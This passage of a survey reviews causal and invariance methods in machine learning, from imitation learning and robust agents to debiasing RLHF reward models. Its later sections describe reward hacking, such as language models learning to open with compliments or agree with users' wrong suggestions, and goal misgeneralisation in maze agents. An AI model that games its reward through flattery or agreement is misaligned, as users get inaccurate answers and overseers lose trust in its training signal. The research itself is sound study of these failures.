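The first term makes the two outputs agree. A constant output would achieve that too, so the second term rewards entropy, or variety, in the outputs. Any dependence on style would make the outputs disagree, and discarding part of the content would reduce their variety. They proved that the best encoder keeps all the information about content and nothing else, although it may mix the content variables. Contrastive methods such as SimCLR approximately minimise this loss when they use many comparison images.

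The proof assumes unlimited data, a smooth and invertible f, a known number of content variables, and alterations that can change every style variable but never the content. "Content" here means whatever the alterations do not change, and it need not be a cause or an effect of any later target.

In experiments on rendered 3D objects, with seven classes and a known causal graph, the features learned depended heavily on the alterations. When von Kügelgen and colleagues used only small crops, the features predicted the background's colour perfectly but scored 0.14 on the object's class, about chance for seven equally common classes. Both class and background colour survive cropping, so in theory the encoder should keep both. Of the two, it kept only the background colour, which was easier to match. Adding colour distortion raised the class score to 1.00 and removed the background colour. The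 features also retained the position of the spotlight, which has nothing to do with the class.

### Algorithms on larger inputs

For computer algorithms, unlike photographs, one can often work out exactly which changes to the input are harmless. In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation*, Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues (2023) trained networks to carry out classical algorithms and tested them on inputs larger than the training inputs. They adapted their penalty from ReLIC's, but their training does use labels, because the data include hints, which are records of the algorithm's intermediate states.

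Each step of an algorithm depends on only part of its current state. Bubble sort starts by comparing the first two numbers, so the lists [2, 1, 3] and [2, 1, 5, 3] have the same first step. Inserting the 5 right after the 2 would change that step, because bubble sort would then compare 2 with 5. The Hint-ReLIC method enlarges an input with items that leave the next step unchanged, and trains the network to represent that step the same way for both versions. The enlarged inputs were at most one item larger than the largest training example, so the network was not trained on inputs of the test sizes.

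The scores below are F1 on the larger inputs. The baseline learns to predict the hints directly.

| Algorithm | Baseline | No hints | Hint-ReLIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heapsort | 32.1% | 68.5% | 95.2% |
| Strongly connected components | 38.5% | 57.6% | 76.8% |
| Floyd–Warshall (shortest paths) | 46.5% | 40.8% | 72.2% |
| Binary search | 74.6% | 93.2% | 89.7% |
| Breadth-first search | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.0% |

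Hint-ReLIC did better than the baseline on 15 of 17 algorithms. For heapsort, ignoring the hints was enough to produce more than half of the gain, so the fairer comparison is with the middle column, where Hint-ReLIC also did better on 15 of 17. Bevilacqua and colleagues chose mostly algorithms on which earlier networks had struggled. The results are among the clearest gains for a causal penalty under a real change in the inputs, and they come from a setting where the designer knows the mechanism.

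### Recovering the causal variables themselves

Causal representation learning has a more ambitious aim, which is to recover the variables that produced the data, and sometimes the causal graph between them. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested one method from each of three families. Their guarantees depend on what data are available:

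| Method | Data required | What theory says it can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Environments in which an intervention affects one causal variable at a time, covering every variable | Each variable and the graph |
| Multiview | Several kinds of measurement that share some causes | The shared causes, as a group |
| CITRIS | A time series that records which variable each intervention affected | Each variable |

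These guarantees leave harmless ambiguities, such as the order and scale of the variables, and assume unlimited data. The contrastive method also assumes that the causal relations are linear with Gaussian noise, and that the process turning the variables into images is noiseless.

The test system was a tunnel with a coloured light source, two rotating polarising filters, several sensors and a camera. The five causal variables were the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. An ordinary supervised network could recover all five from the images, so the images contained the necessary information.

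None of the three methods consistently recovered the variables. With 60,000 images, the contrastive method's features had an average correlation of only 0.29 with the true variables. On images from a noiseless simulator of the same tunnel, the correlation was 0.89, which suggests that camera and sensor noise was the problem. CITRIS had an average R² of only 0.09 on real data and 0.12 on simulated data. The multiview method recovered the colours but not the filter angles, even though one of its inputs was an almost perfect measurement of each angle. The researchers chose how the five variables influenced one another to match each method's assumptions, so recovering the variables would probably be harder in applications where those assumptions are doubtful.

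Inferring a graph between variables that are already measured seems easier. *CDFM* (2026) reports that a detector pretrained entirely on synthetic mechanisms performs well on measured variables from the same kind of light tunnel.

Newer methods also do well on data that fit their assumptions. *Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity* (2026) reports an average correlation of about 0.95 between the recovered and true variables on synthetic time series. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) recovered the exact graph between four yes-or-no variables from images of balls. *CausalVerse* (2025) provides realistic simulated scenes with known variables, so methods can be compared on data their inventors did not design. Methods still need tests with real noise, like the light tunnel.

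### Whether separated features help later tasks

Separating variables is of little use unless it improves later predictions or decisions. To study whether it does, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, trained 240 encoders on simulated images of a robot finger and a cube. They then froze the encoders and trained 11,520 policies, which choose the finger's movements from the encoder's features. The encoders varied in how disentangled they were, meaning how closely each feature corresponded to a single factor, such as the cube's colour or one of its coordinates. Disentanglement does not require a causal graph, so the study is only an indirect test of causal features.

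The policies trained on cubes of four colours. One test used colours that were new to the policy but not to the encoder, and a harder test used colours that were new to both. When the task was to reach the cube, disentanglement correlated weakly with reward in the easier test and not at all in the harder one. The weak correlation disappeared after Träuble and colleagues adjusted for how accurately a small network could predict the factors from the features. Disentangled encoders had done slightly better because they kept more usable information. A penalty that encouraged policies to use few features improved performance on new colours but did not make disentanglement more useful.

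Träuble and colleagues predicted success better with a test that takes about 1/1,000 as much computation as learning to reach the cube. They trained a small network to predict the factors from the features using some cube colours, then measured its error on others. The test's results correlated with the policies' rewards under similar shifts, including on the real robot. They used the test to select 50 policies trained only in simulation and ran them on the real robot with green and blue cubes. About 80% brought the finger to within 5 cm of the cube. Adding noise to the images while training the encoder also helped, both on unfamiliar colours and on the real robot.

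The test needs only a few labelled images from the new conditions, so it is a practical way to choose between encoders trained with any objective.

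## Reinforcement learning agents

A reinforcement learning agent collects its own training data. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the total reward over an episode. The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, plus chance.

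### What an agent can learn by acting

Every action is an intervention, so an agent that acts can avoid some errors caused by learning from records. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of doctors who prescribe an aggressive treatment mainly to patients who seem severely ill. With invented numbers, suppose half of all patients have a severe illness, and doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones.

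| Patients | Survival with treatment | Survival without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 50% | 40% |
| Mild cases | 95% | 90% |
| Everyone, in the doctors' records | 59% | 80% |
| Everyone, with treatment at random | 72.5% | 65% |

The treatment helps both groups, but it looks harmful in the records because most of the treated patients were severely ill. An agent that chose treatments at random would get the results in the last row and correctly conclude that the treatment helps, even if it never observed how ill anyone was.

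But an agent can test a feature by acting only if it can change that feature. Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, describe a robot that must pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. The keys are red or green in training and grey in the test. The robot can't change a key's colour, so it can't learn from practice in the training rooms that the colour is irrelevant. An agent's own behaviour can also create correlations. Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2023) point out in *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* that when an agent gets better at reaching a goal, it spends more time near that goal, so the agent's position becomes correlated with the goal's in its data.

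### Causal confusion in imitation learning

Many agents start by copying an expert. In behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, a network learns to predict the expert's action from the expert's observations through ordinary supervised learning. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that this can go wrong in an unusual way.

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can predict braking very well from the light, but the light is an effect of braking. Once the network is driving, the light comes on only after the network brakes, so a policy that relies on it fails to brake for a pedestrian. A network that sees only the road has to rely on the pedestrian as the cue to brake, and it drives better despite having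 less information.

To measure the effect, de Haan and colleagues used five standard control tasks: MountainCar, in which a weak car must climb a hill; Hopper, a one-legged hopping robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They compared each original task with a confounded version that added the previous action to the observation. The Atari games displayed this action as a small number in the corner of the screen. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same.

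Both versions of the policy predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. When the policies controlled the agent, the confounded version either needed many more demonstrations to match the other or never matched it. In Pong, the confounded version had lower error on held-out demonstrations but earned less reward, so validation on expert data would have selected the worse policy.

De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier driving experiment that shows the same pattern. The experiment used two networks that were identical except that one also received the car's recent positions.

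| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out demonstrations (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision counts vary a lot between runs, and nobody tested which part of the history the network used. Still, it's hard to explain otherwise why extra information would both improve the predictions and halve the distance.

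### Repairing the policy by intervention

Statistical tests on the demonstrations can't identify which variables cause the expert's actions here. In MountainCar, the two true causes and the nuisance variable all carried substantial information about the expert's action. The standard test measures whether a variable still carries information once the previous state and action are known. On that measure, all three dropped below 0.03 bits, and the nuisance variable had the highest value. Because the physics is deterministic, the previous state and action already determine the current state, so the test wrongly rejects the true causes.

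The repair therefore lets the policy act:

1. Represent each possible set of causes by a mask G, with a 1 for every observed variable the policy may use and a 0 for every other.
2. Train one network on the demonstrations with the input (X∘G, G), drawing the masks at random. This yields a policy for every mask.
3. Pick a mask, run its policy for one episode and record the return.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the return from the mask. Use its coefficients wᵢ to choose the next mask, including variable i with probability σ(wᵢ/τ), where σ is the logistic function and τ sets how much to explore.
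5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, then keep the most probable mask.

With 30 variables there are over a billion masks, but the regression has only 31 coefficients. It assumes that each variable adds to or subtracts from the return independently of the others. In a second version, the expert supplies the action for the states where the masked policies disagree most.

On MountainCar and Hopper, the method found the correct masks and came close to the unconfounded policy's reward after tens of episodes. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains an agent until a classifier can't distinguish its behaviour from the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes on Hopper. DAgger, a standard method that repeatedly collects corrections from the expert, needed hundreds of expert queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper.

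For the Atari games, a separate network first compressed each screen into 30 or 50 features. With masks chosen by return, the policy matched the unconfounded policy on the same features in Pong and UpNDown and outperformed the confounded one in Enduro. Querying the expert did not help in these games. The features also need to separate causes from nuisance variables. When de Haan and colleagues used a random rotation to mix MountainCar's variables, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with test episodes and from −140 to −165 with expert queries.

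The method works because it tries candidate policies under deployment conditions, much as a few labelled examples from a new hospital help to choose between feature sets. It needs a safe place to run bad policies and a way to measure how well they perform. De Haan and colleagues tested it only on nuisances they added themselves.

It is less clear whether adversarial imitation avoids the problem. De Haan and colleagues found no significant difference between GAIL's learning curves with and without the nuisance. *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) reports that GAIL and every other baseline failed when nuisance variables were present, while a method that also plans ahead at decision time was much more robust. The 2022 tests involved transfer without further training, which may explain the difference. GAIL acts in its environment during training, so it can learn not to rely on a cue that misleads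 it there, but it cannot adjust to a cue that changes afterwards.

More recent work has studied robot arms. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) placed six irrelevant cubes in fixed positions during simulated training and then changed the surroundings. Its method, Causal-ACT, succeeded in 82% to 96% of trials across the shifts tested.

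### Environments that share hidden states

Several methods adapt the invariance penalties to agents that learn from reward. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) considers families of environments that share hidden states, dynamics and rewards but differ in their observations. For example, a dishwashing robot might work in kitchens that differ only in their wallpaper. Each observation must determine the hidden state, so the robot can always tell where the dishes are. If an encoder recovers that state, a policy that is optimal in the training kitchens is also optimal in all the others, as *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) notes.

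The features worth keeping include indirect causes of the reward as well as direct ones. In CartPole, where an agent moves a cart to balance a pole, the current reward depends only on the cart's position and the pole's angle. The return also depends on how fast both are moving, because the velocities determine later positions and angles. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, it is enough to keep the reward's direct causes and all of their causes, traced back through time.

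The linear method finds this set by applying invariant causal prediction repeatedly. It searches for the causes of the reward, then for the causes of each variable found, until it finds no new variables. With n variables, it runs each search at significance level α/n.

For images, they train a network with the loss

next-observation error + α_R · reward error − α_C · H

The network has a shared encoder, whose features must predict the reward, and a separate encoder for each environment, which can encode details such as the wallpaper. A classifier predicts the environment from the shared features, and H is the entropy of its prediction. H is highest when the classifier gives every environment equal probability, so the last term removes information about the environment from the shared features.

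When trained with two background colours, this method predicted the motion of a simulated running robot against new backgrounds better than training on the pooled data did. IRM improved slowly and was very sensitive to its settings. In an imitation task with new camera angles, the method's error still grew during training, but more slowly than the baselines' error. In a CartPole task, the observations contained a noisy copy of the true state and a noise-free copy multiplied by 1 or 2, depending on the environment. When the multiplier changed to 3, the method's performance dropped far less than that of ordinary training or IRM.

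Like the unconditional penalties on image features, the entropy term can remove useful information, because an agent may visit different states in different environments. If the robot stays near the sink in one kitchen, its position reveals which kitchen it is in, so the entropy term penalizes that feature even though the policy needs it.

### Invariant policies

Sonar and colleagues apply the IRM constraint to actions instead of predictions. With R_d for the expected return in environment d, they solve

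```
maximise over Φ and π:   Σ_d R_d(π∘Φ)
subject to:              π maximises R_d(π̄∘Φ) over all π̄, in every d
```

Here Φ turns observations into features and π turns features into actions. In practice, the method keeps one policy for each environment and uses their average to choose actions. It updates the policies in turn, changing each one to raise the average policy's return in that one's environment.

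Sonar and colleagues report that their method generalised significantly better than standard training on new key colours, on a linear control problem with distracting observations and on doors with varying physical properties. After training only on doors with low hinge friction, the robot tended to push with the outside of its hook under the standard method, but tended to hook the handle securely under theirs.

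The constraint alone can't explain the result with the keys. A policy that looks for "a red or green key" is optimal in both training environments, so it satisfies the constraint, yet it may ignore a grey key. In the key task, unlike the coloured digits, no conflict between environments rules out colour. Any advantage on grey keys must come partly from how the alternating training searches for a policy.

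### Separating correlated features

Dunion and colleagues start from a different problem. Suppose an object's size affects how an agent should act, and its colour correlates with its size in training. Many methods try to give each property its own feature by making the features independent. Because size and colour are correlated, such a method tends to encode both in one feature, which then changes when a large object appears in an unfamiliar colour.

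Their penalty, CMID, asks only for conditional independence. If zⁿ is one feature, z⁻ⁿ is all the others and a is the action, the aim is

I(zⁿₜ ; z⁻ⁿₜ | zⁿₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) = 0

I stands for conditional mutual information, which is how much information the other features add about the feature beyond what its previous value and the previous action already provide. In theory the condition should include the whole history, but using two or three previous steps slowed learning in the tests.

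To estimate this quantity, the method makes false sets of features from real ones by replacing the other features with those from a different moment that had a similar previous value and action. A discriminator learns to tell real sets from false ones, and the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable.

Dunion and colleagues tested the penalty on four simulated control tasks. Each task had two versions of the body that needed different policies, such as a cart with a long or a short pole. In training, one version was blue 95% of the time and the other was green 95% of the time. The test reversed these colours. SVEA is the base algorithm, and TED is a rival penalty that assumes independent features.

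| Task | SVEA | SVEA with TED | SVEA with CMID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole | 233 | 577 | 746 |
| Walk | 461 | 543 | 794 |
| Spin an object with a finger | 634 | 755 | 940 |
| Stand on one leg | 686 | 624 | 826 |

These are average returns over five runs, before any training on the new colours. Across the four tasks and two shifts (reversed colours and random colours), the average improvement over SVEA was 77%. The pole task accounts for much of this, and the median improvement was just over 50%. On the same task in 216 unfamiliar colours, the average return rose from 220 to 692. The penalty increased the running time by 67%.

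The experiments are more convincing than the theory. An object's size and colour stay fixed during an episode, so any feature built only from them is determined by its previous value, and the condition holds even if the feature mixes size with colour. The condition is more restrictive for features that change over time. Even so, the version without conditioning did worse, both in training and after the shift.

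The agent learns which feature to ignore from the reward, not the penalty, using the one episode in twenty where the colour is misleading. When only one episode in a hundred was misleading, CMID performed worse, though still well above SVEA. If the colour always matched the body in training, the reward would not favour either cue.

### Penalties on rewards, and rewards for influence

An invariance penalty can also apply to the reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations, and adversarial imitation uses a classifier's score much like a reward. Suppose an expert puts cups on a shelf that is blue in one kitchen and white in another. A reward for putting cups on blue surfaces explains only the first kitchen's demonstrations, so a penalty that requires one reward to explain both would rule it out. If every kitchen had a blue shelf, the penalty would not rule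 out this wrong reward. The penalty is harder to apply in adversarial training because the data used to compare environments changes with the imitator's behaviour.

In 2016, Lopez-Paz proposed a regulariser that promotes causal interventions on an effect of interest. The closest existing method is a reward for causal influence, which the agent receives when its choice of action makes a difference to some object. Influence is measured as the mutual information between the action and the object's next state, given the current state. Suppose a door opens with probability 0.9 if the agent pushes it and 0.1 otherwise. If the agent pushes half the time, the influence is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If the agent is across the room, where pushing does nothing, the influence is zero.

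A reward for influencing the environment doesn't require a detector of causal direction, because the agent chooses the action and so the direction is known. The reward can lead an agent to explore the parts of its environment that it can affect. But it doesn't limit which features the policy uses to choose actions, and an agent can earn it without doing anything useful, for example by flicking a light switch.

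### When the spurious features are already known

In their survey, da Costa Cunha and colleagues introduced CausalPPO, a version of the standard reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. They tested it on CartPole, adding eight features to the usual four. The extra features indicated the best action during training but were pure noise in the test.

| CartPole version | PPO, training | PPO, test | CausalPPO, training | CausalPPO, test |
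|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 416 | 15 | 500 | 500 |
| Long pole | 460 | 23 | 487 | 487 |
| Heavy pole | 490 | 14 | 346 | 347 |

CausalPPO is ordinary PPO with the eight spurious features removed from its input. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues acknowledge this and call it causal correctness by construction. The comparison shows how badly an agent can fail when it relies on a shortcut, but the method assumes that someone has already identified the spurious features, which is the hard part. With the heavy pole, CausalPPO's shift gap is almost zero, but it balances the pole less well than in the other versions.

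### Must a robust agent learn a causal model?

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that robustness to enough different shifts requires causal knowledge. They measured robustness by regret, the expected utility an agent loses compared with the best policy for the same environment. The shifts are local interventions and random mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores all other variables, such as fixing it at a constant or adding 2 to it.

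Suppose an agent's regret is at most δ under all these shifts. For almost every decision problem that meets the theorem's assumptions, the agent's policies contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that influences its utility. For small δ, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and if the agent is optimal, the model is exact. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies under these shifts.

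A small invented case shows how decisions can reveal causes. An agent must guess whether Y is 0 or 1, and it knows which shift has taken place but not the value of any variable. The shift sets Y to 0 with probability q and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If Y was originally 1 with probability p, it is now 1 with probability (1 − q)p. The best guess switches from 1 to 0 when this probability falls below one half, so an observer who sees the guess switch at q = 0.375 can work out that p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

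The shift can also fix another variable, X. If the guess switches at q = 0.44 when X is 1 and at q = 0.17 when X is 0, then Y equals 1 with probability 0.9 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. X therefore causes Y, and the observer has measured the size of the effect from the agent's guesses alone. The proof applies the same idea to whole networks of variables.

The original theorem excludes tasks where the agent's actions affect its surroundings, which rules out most reinforcement learning. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extended it to such tasks, including sequential ones where the agent observes only part of the state. According to *General agents contain world models* (2025), an agent that generalises to new goals in a fixed environment, rather than to distribution shifts, needn't know how variables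 at the same moment influence one another.

The theorem doesn't show that causal regularisers are needed. It describes what a robust agent must have learned, and Richens and Everitt stress that it holds however the agent was trained. Ordinary training on sufficiently varied environments could produce the same knowledge. A regulariser also can't supply causal information that the training data lack.

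The required model also contains more than most causal penalties would keep. In one of their examples, the label causes the features, and a robust agent has to model how it does so. A doctor who moves to a ward where a drug suppresses coughing should know how illness produces coughs and how the drug changes that. A policy trained to ignore coughs wouldn't need to model either. The theorem also requires low regret under every local shift in every variable, which is far more than most applications demand. An agent that faces only a few kinds of change may need only a small part of the model.

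### Goals that accompany the reward

A spurious cue can affect what an agent pursues as well as how it acts. An agent trained to reach a red cross gets the same reward whether it has learned to seek red crosses, crosses in general or anything red. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when such an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation. This can be worse than an ordinary failure, since the agent still has the skill to reach that goal.

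An agent can also acquire a wrong goal from a learned reward. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which reward functions learned from pairwise preferences relied on the wrong features, even when trained on many comparisons.

One proposal is to use causal representation learning to model human preferences. The agent would learn separate variables for the things people care about and request demonstrations in situations designed to separate correlated features. Its stated limitations are that these techniques are immature and may require too many resources, and that features which always occur together can't be separated. In the light-tunnel experiments, three causal representation learning methods failed to recover five variables reliably, which is further reason for caution. Even an accurate model of human preferences wouldn't ensure that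 the agent acts on them.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied which goals agents actually acquire. They trained small image networks in 8-by-8 mazes, where reaching an object of a particular colour and shape earned a reward. Twelve agents trained on a single goal, and another 96 trained on one goal and then a second. Each of the 108 agents then ran 100 episodes in each of 276 test environments, one for every possible pair of 24 objects. Most of these environments contained colours, shapes or combinations that the agent had never had as a goal.

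The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and predicted that the agent would usually choose the object with the higher score. This was right for 89.7% of pairs not used to fit the scores. Three patterns stood out:

- Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour. The cross was the most influential feature and black the least.
- Features of the first goal kept their value after training on the second, even when the second goal didn't include them.
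- A feature that both goals shared became more valuable, while the new feature in the second goal gained less value than it would have otherwise.

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model in which a few hidden values, such as the value of "red", change during training in whatever direction would earn more reward. In a simplified version with invented numbers, an agent pursues an object reliably once the values of its colour and shape add up to 4, and shape gains value three times as fast as colour. Training on a red cross gives "cross" a value of 3 and "red" a value of 1. If the next goal is a black cross, the total starts at 3 and has to rise by only 1, so "cross" rises to 3.75 and "black" to 0.25. Training on the black cross from the start would have given "black" a value of 1. "Red" keeps its value of 1 throughout, so the agent now prefers a red cross to the black one it has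 just trained on, and reversing the order of the goals reverses this preference.

The full model predicts the choices of agents trained on types of sequence that were not used to fit it. The agents are small networks in simple mazes, and it is unclear how far the patterns extend to larger systems. Still, the patterns suggest that the order of training tasks can matter as much as their content.

A second set of runs brought the total to 298 agents. In these runs, some mazes also contained a distractor, an object that gives no reward. A distractor can supply the missing evidence about the goal. If it is a red ring near the red cross, an agent that seeks anything red will waste time on it and earn less. Mazes that contain only a red cross lack that evidence, and adding a penalty can't provide it.

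## Reward models for language models

No formula can score a language model's explanation of a contract or draft of a letter. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, on people's choices between pairs of answers, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model relies on a spurious feature, the language model learns to produce that feature.

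### How a reward model picks up the wrong features

Each training example contains a prompt x and two answers, y_w, which the rater preferred, and y_l, which the rater rejected. The reward model gives each answer a score r(x, y). The Bradley–Terry model converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers the first answer:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ is again the logistic function

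A lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training minimises the average of

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Training a reward model on pairs of answers is a form of empirical risk minimisation, so it favours any feature that helps to separate preferred answers from rejected ones. If raters chose the longer answer in 60% of otherwise similar pairs, giving length some weight lowers the loss.

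Length may even be one cause of a rater's choice. The causal diagram in *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) includes a direct arrow from the spurious attribute to the preference label, because human labels are often biased. Length is spurious only because the developer wants to predict quality, which the label measures imperfectly. Someone has to decide which influences on raters are legitimate, because preference data alone cannot determine this.

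The language model's training then magnifies small errors in the reward. It usually maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model, and the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

reference probability × exp(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose, hypothetically, that opening with a compliment adds 0.5 to the reward and β is 0.1. The odds of a compliment then rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. If 1% of the reference model's answers opened with a compliment, about 60% of the new model's would. Exploiting a flawed reward in this way is called reward hacking.

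In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found such flaws in all five reward models they tested, four of which were near the state of the art. They added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that each reward model could answer correctly, and the models then favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Prefacing a correct answer with an expression of uncertainty reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6%. An older model favoured wordy answers, but several newer ones penalised them, apparently because their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length. Formatting can matter too. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures biases by counting paragraphs, bold markers and exclamation marks.

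### Penalising dependence on a named trait

Wang and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) penalty described earlier for image features. They sort the answers into bins by the unwanted trait, such as length, and minimise

Bradley–Terry loss + λ · Σ MMD(rewards in bin m, rewards in bin m′)

where the sum runs over all pairs of bins. The method needs a value of the trait for every answer, but no edited answers. A conditional version applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers.

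They judged the method by the language models it produced when used with PPO. In one test, they added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer in 80% of pairs and to the rejected answer in the other 20%. They then sampled 50 answers to each test prompt and measured the share of prompts for which all 50 contained the phrase. It was 92.7% with an ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the plain penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one.

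The measure is strict, which makes the improvement hard to interpret. If a model used the phrase in 90% of its answers, independently, all 50 answers would contain it for only about 0.5% of prompts. The drop to 19.8% therefore doesn't show that the phrase became rare.

In another test, the language model had to classify the sentiment of reviews. Wang and colleagues filtered the training data so that every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food. The table gives the accuracy on test reviews that did not mention the concept, averaged over three concepts per dataset.

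| Reward model | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon shoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.0% | 74.4% | 59.5% |
| Plain penalty | 97.2% | 87.9% | 58.3% |
| Conditional penalty | 98.1% | 60.6% | 84.2% |

The conditional penalty reduced the concept's influence the most on all three datasets, but it made the IMDB classifier much less accurate. The plain penalty did not improve accuracy on the Amazon reviews. A user would have to try both versions.

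The bins also combine answers to different prompts, whereas the language model's training depends on how the reward ranks answers to the same prompt. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this difference matters for another correction, which subtracts the overall trend of reward with length. Averaged over five reward models, the correction cut the size of the overall correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average size of the correlation among answers to the same prompt rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. Wang and colleagues' penalty could likewise reduce the overall correlation without reducing it among answers to the same prompt.

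Fein and colleagues correct biases in a trained reward model without retraining it. To correct for length, for example, they average the model's internal states for wordy answers, subtract the average for concise ones, and remove the resulting direction from every new state. The method reduced the biases about length, uncertainty and answer position. It didn't work for agreement with the user, because removing the direction for agreement also made the reward model less likely to agree with users who were right.

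### Training on edited pairs

Edited answers can separate a real quality from a spurious trait directly. In this invented example, a user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk, and the rater prefers A:

- A: "Great question! Boil it for ten minutes."
- B: "Boil it for three minutes."

| Pair | What differs | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Original: A and B | Time and greeting | A preferred |
| Causal edit: A and "Great question! Boil it for three minutes." | Time | A preferred |
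| Neutral edit: A and "Boil it for ten minutes." | Greeting | Tie |

Suppose the reward model gives a points for the right time and b points for the greeting. A leads B by a + b, so training on the original pair alone raises a and b equally. The causal edit rewards only a. For the neutral edit, the loss is

−½ · [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

where d is the difference between the two scores, here b. This loss is lowest when b is zero. The original pair still pushes b upwards, but the push fades as a grows, so b shrinks towards zero.

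Researchers trained classifiers on edited text before they trained reward models on it. *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how people first edited sentences by hand, changing as little as possible to flip the label, for example from positive to negative sentiment. Later projects automated the editing. Researchers hoped that a classifier trained on both versions would ignore whatever the edits left unchanged, such as a film director's name.

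*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) tested counterfactually edited training examples on natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The edited examples improved generalisation no more than a similar number of ordinary examples, and sometimes made the model less robust to difficult cases.

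Fan and colleagues attribute this to what they call myopia. Suppose a review praises both the plot and the acting, and the editor flips its label by changing only the words about the plot. The praise for the acting now appears under both labels, so the classifier learns to ignore it, as it does the director's name. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) shows in a simplified model that if the edited features have small enough weights, training on edited data gives higher test error than training without it. Fan and colleagues added an invariant risk minimization (IRM) penalty and a constraint on the similarity of each pair's unedited features, which improved out-of-distribution accuracy by 1.0% to 5.9%.

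Reward models could have the same problem. If every causal edit changed a number, the reward model could learn to check numbers and overlook dangerous advice. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, therefore edit several qualities, one at a time. Their method, Crome, works as follows:

1. A language model names the qualities that should determine the reward, such as factual accuracy and relevance.
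2. It rewrites answers to raise or lower one quality. The better version gets the "preferred" label.
3. The method takes pairs of answers, both original and edited, and attaches each pair to an unrelated question. These neutral pairs get the "tie" label.
4. It keeps the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or uncertain.
5. It trains on the original and new pairs together, with the Bradley–Terry loss for preferences and the tie loss for neutral pairs.

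Step 3 doesn't require naming the spurious traits. When A and B are paired with an unrelated question about the capital of Peru, the boiling time no longer matters and the greeting is the main remaining difference, so the tie label again pushes b towards zero. The label is questionable when one answer is harmful whatever the question, though Crome's safety scores show no sign that this caused problems.

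RewardBench tests whether a reward model ranks the better of two answers higher. Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier augmentation method that also uses answers to other questions. The scores below are for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B. The pairwise version is trained to compare two answers directly.

| Method | RewardBench, Bradley–Terry | RewardBench, pairwise |
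|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.1% | 81.2% |
| RRM | 83.5% | 82.5% |
| Crome | 85.5% | 87.8% |

Crome improved most over RRM in safety, by 11 to 12 percentage points. On difficult chat questions, its Bradley–Terry version scored 65.8%, below RRM's 69.2%. Srivastava and colleagues also tested 23 kinds of change that preserve an input's meaning, such as paraphrasing, and Crome's pairwise version did better than the other methods on 21 of the 23.

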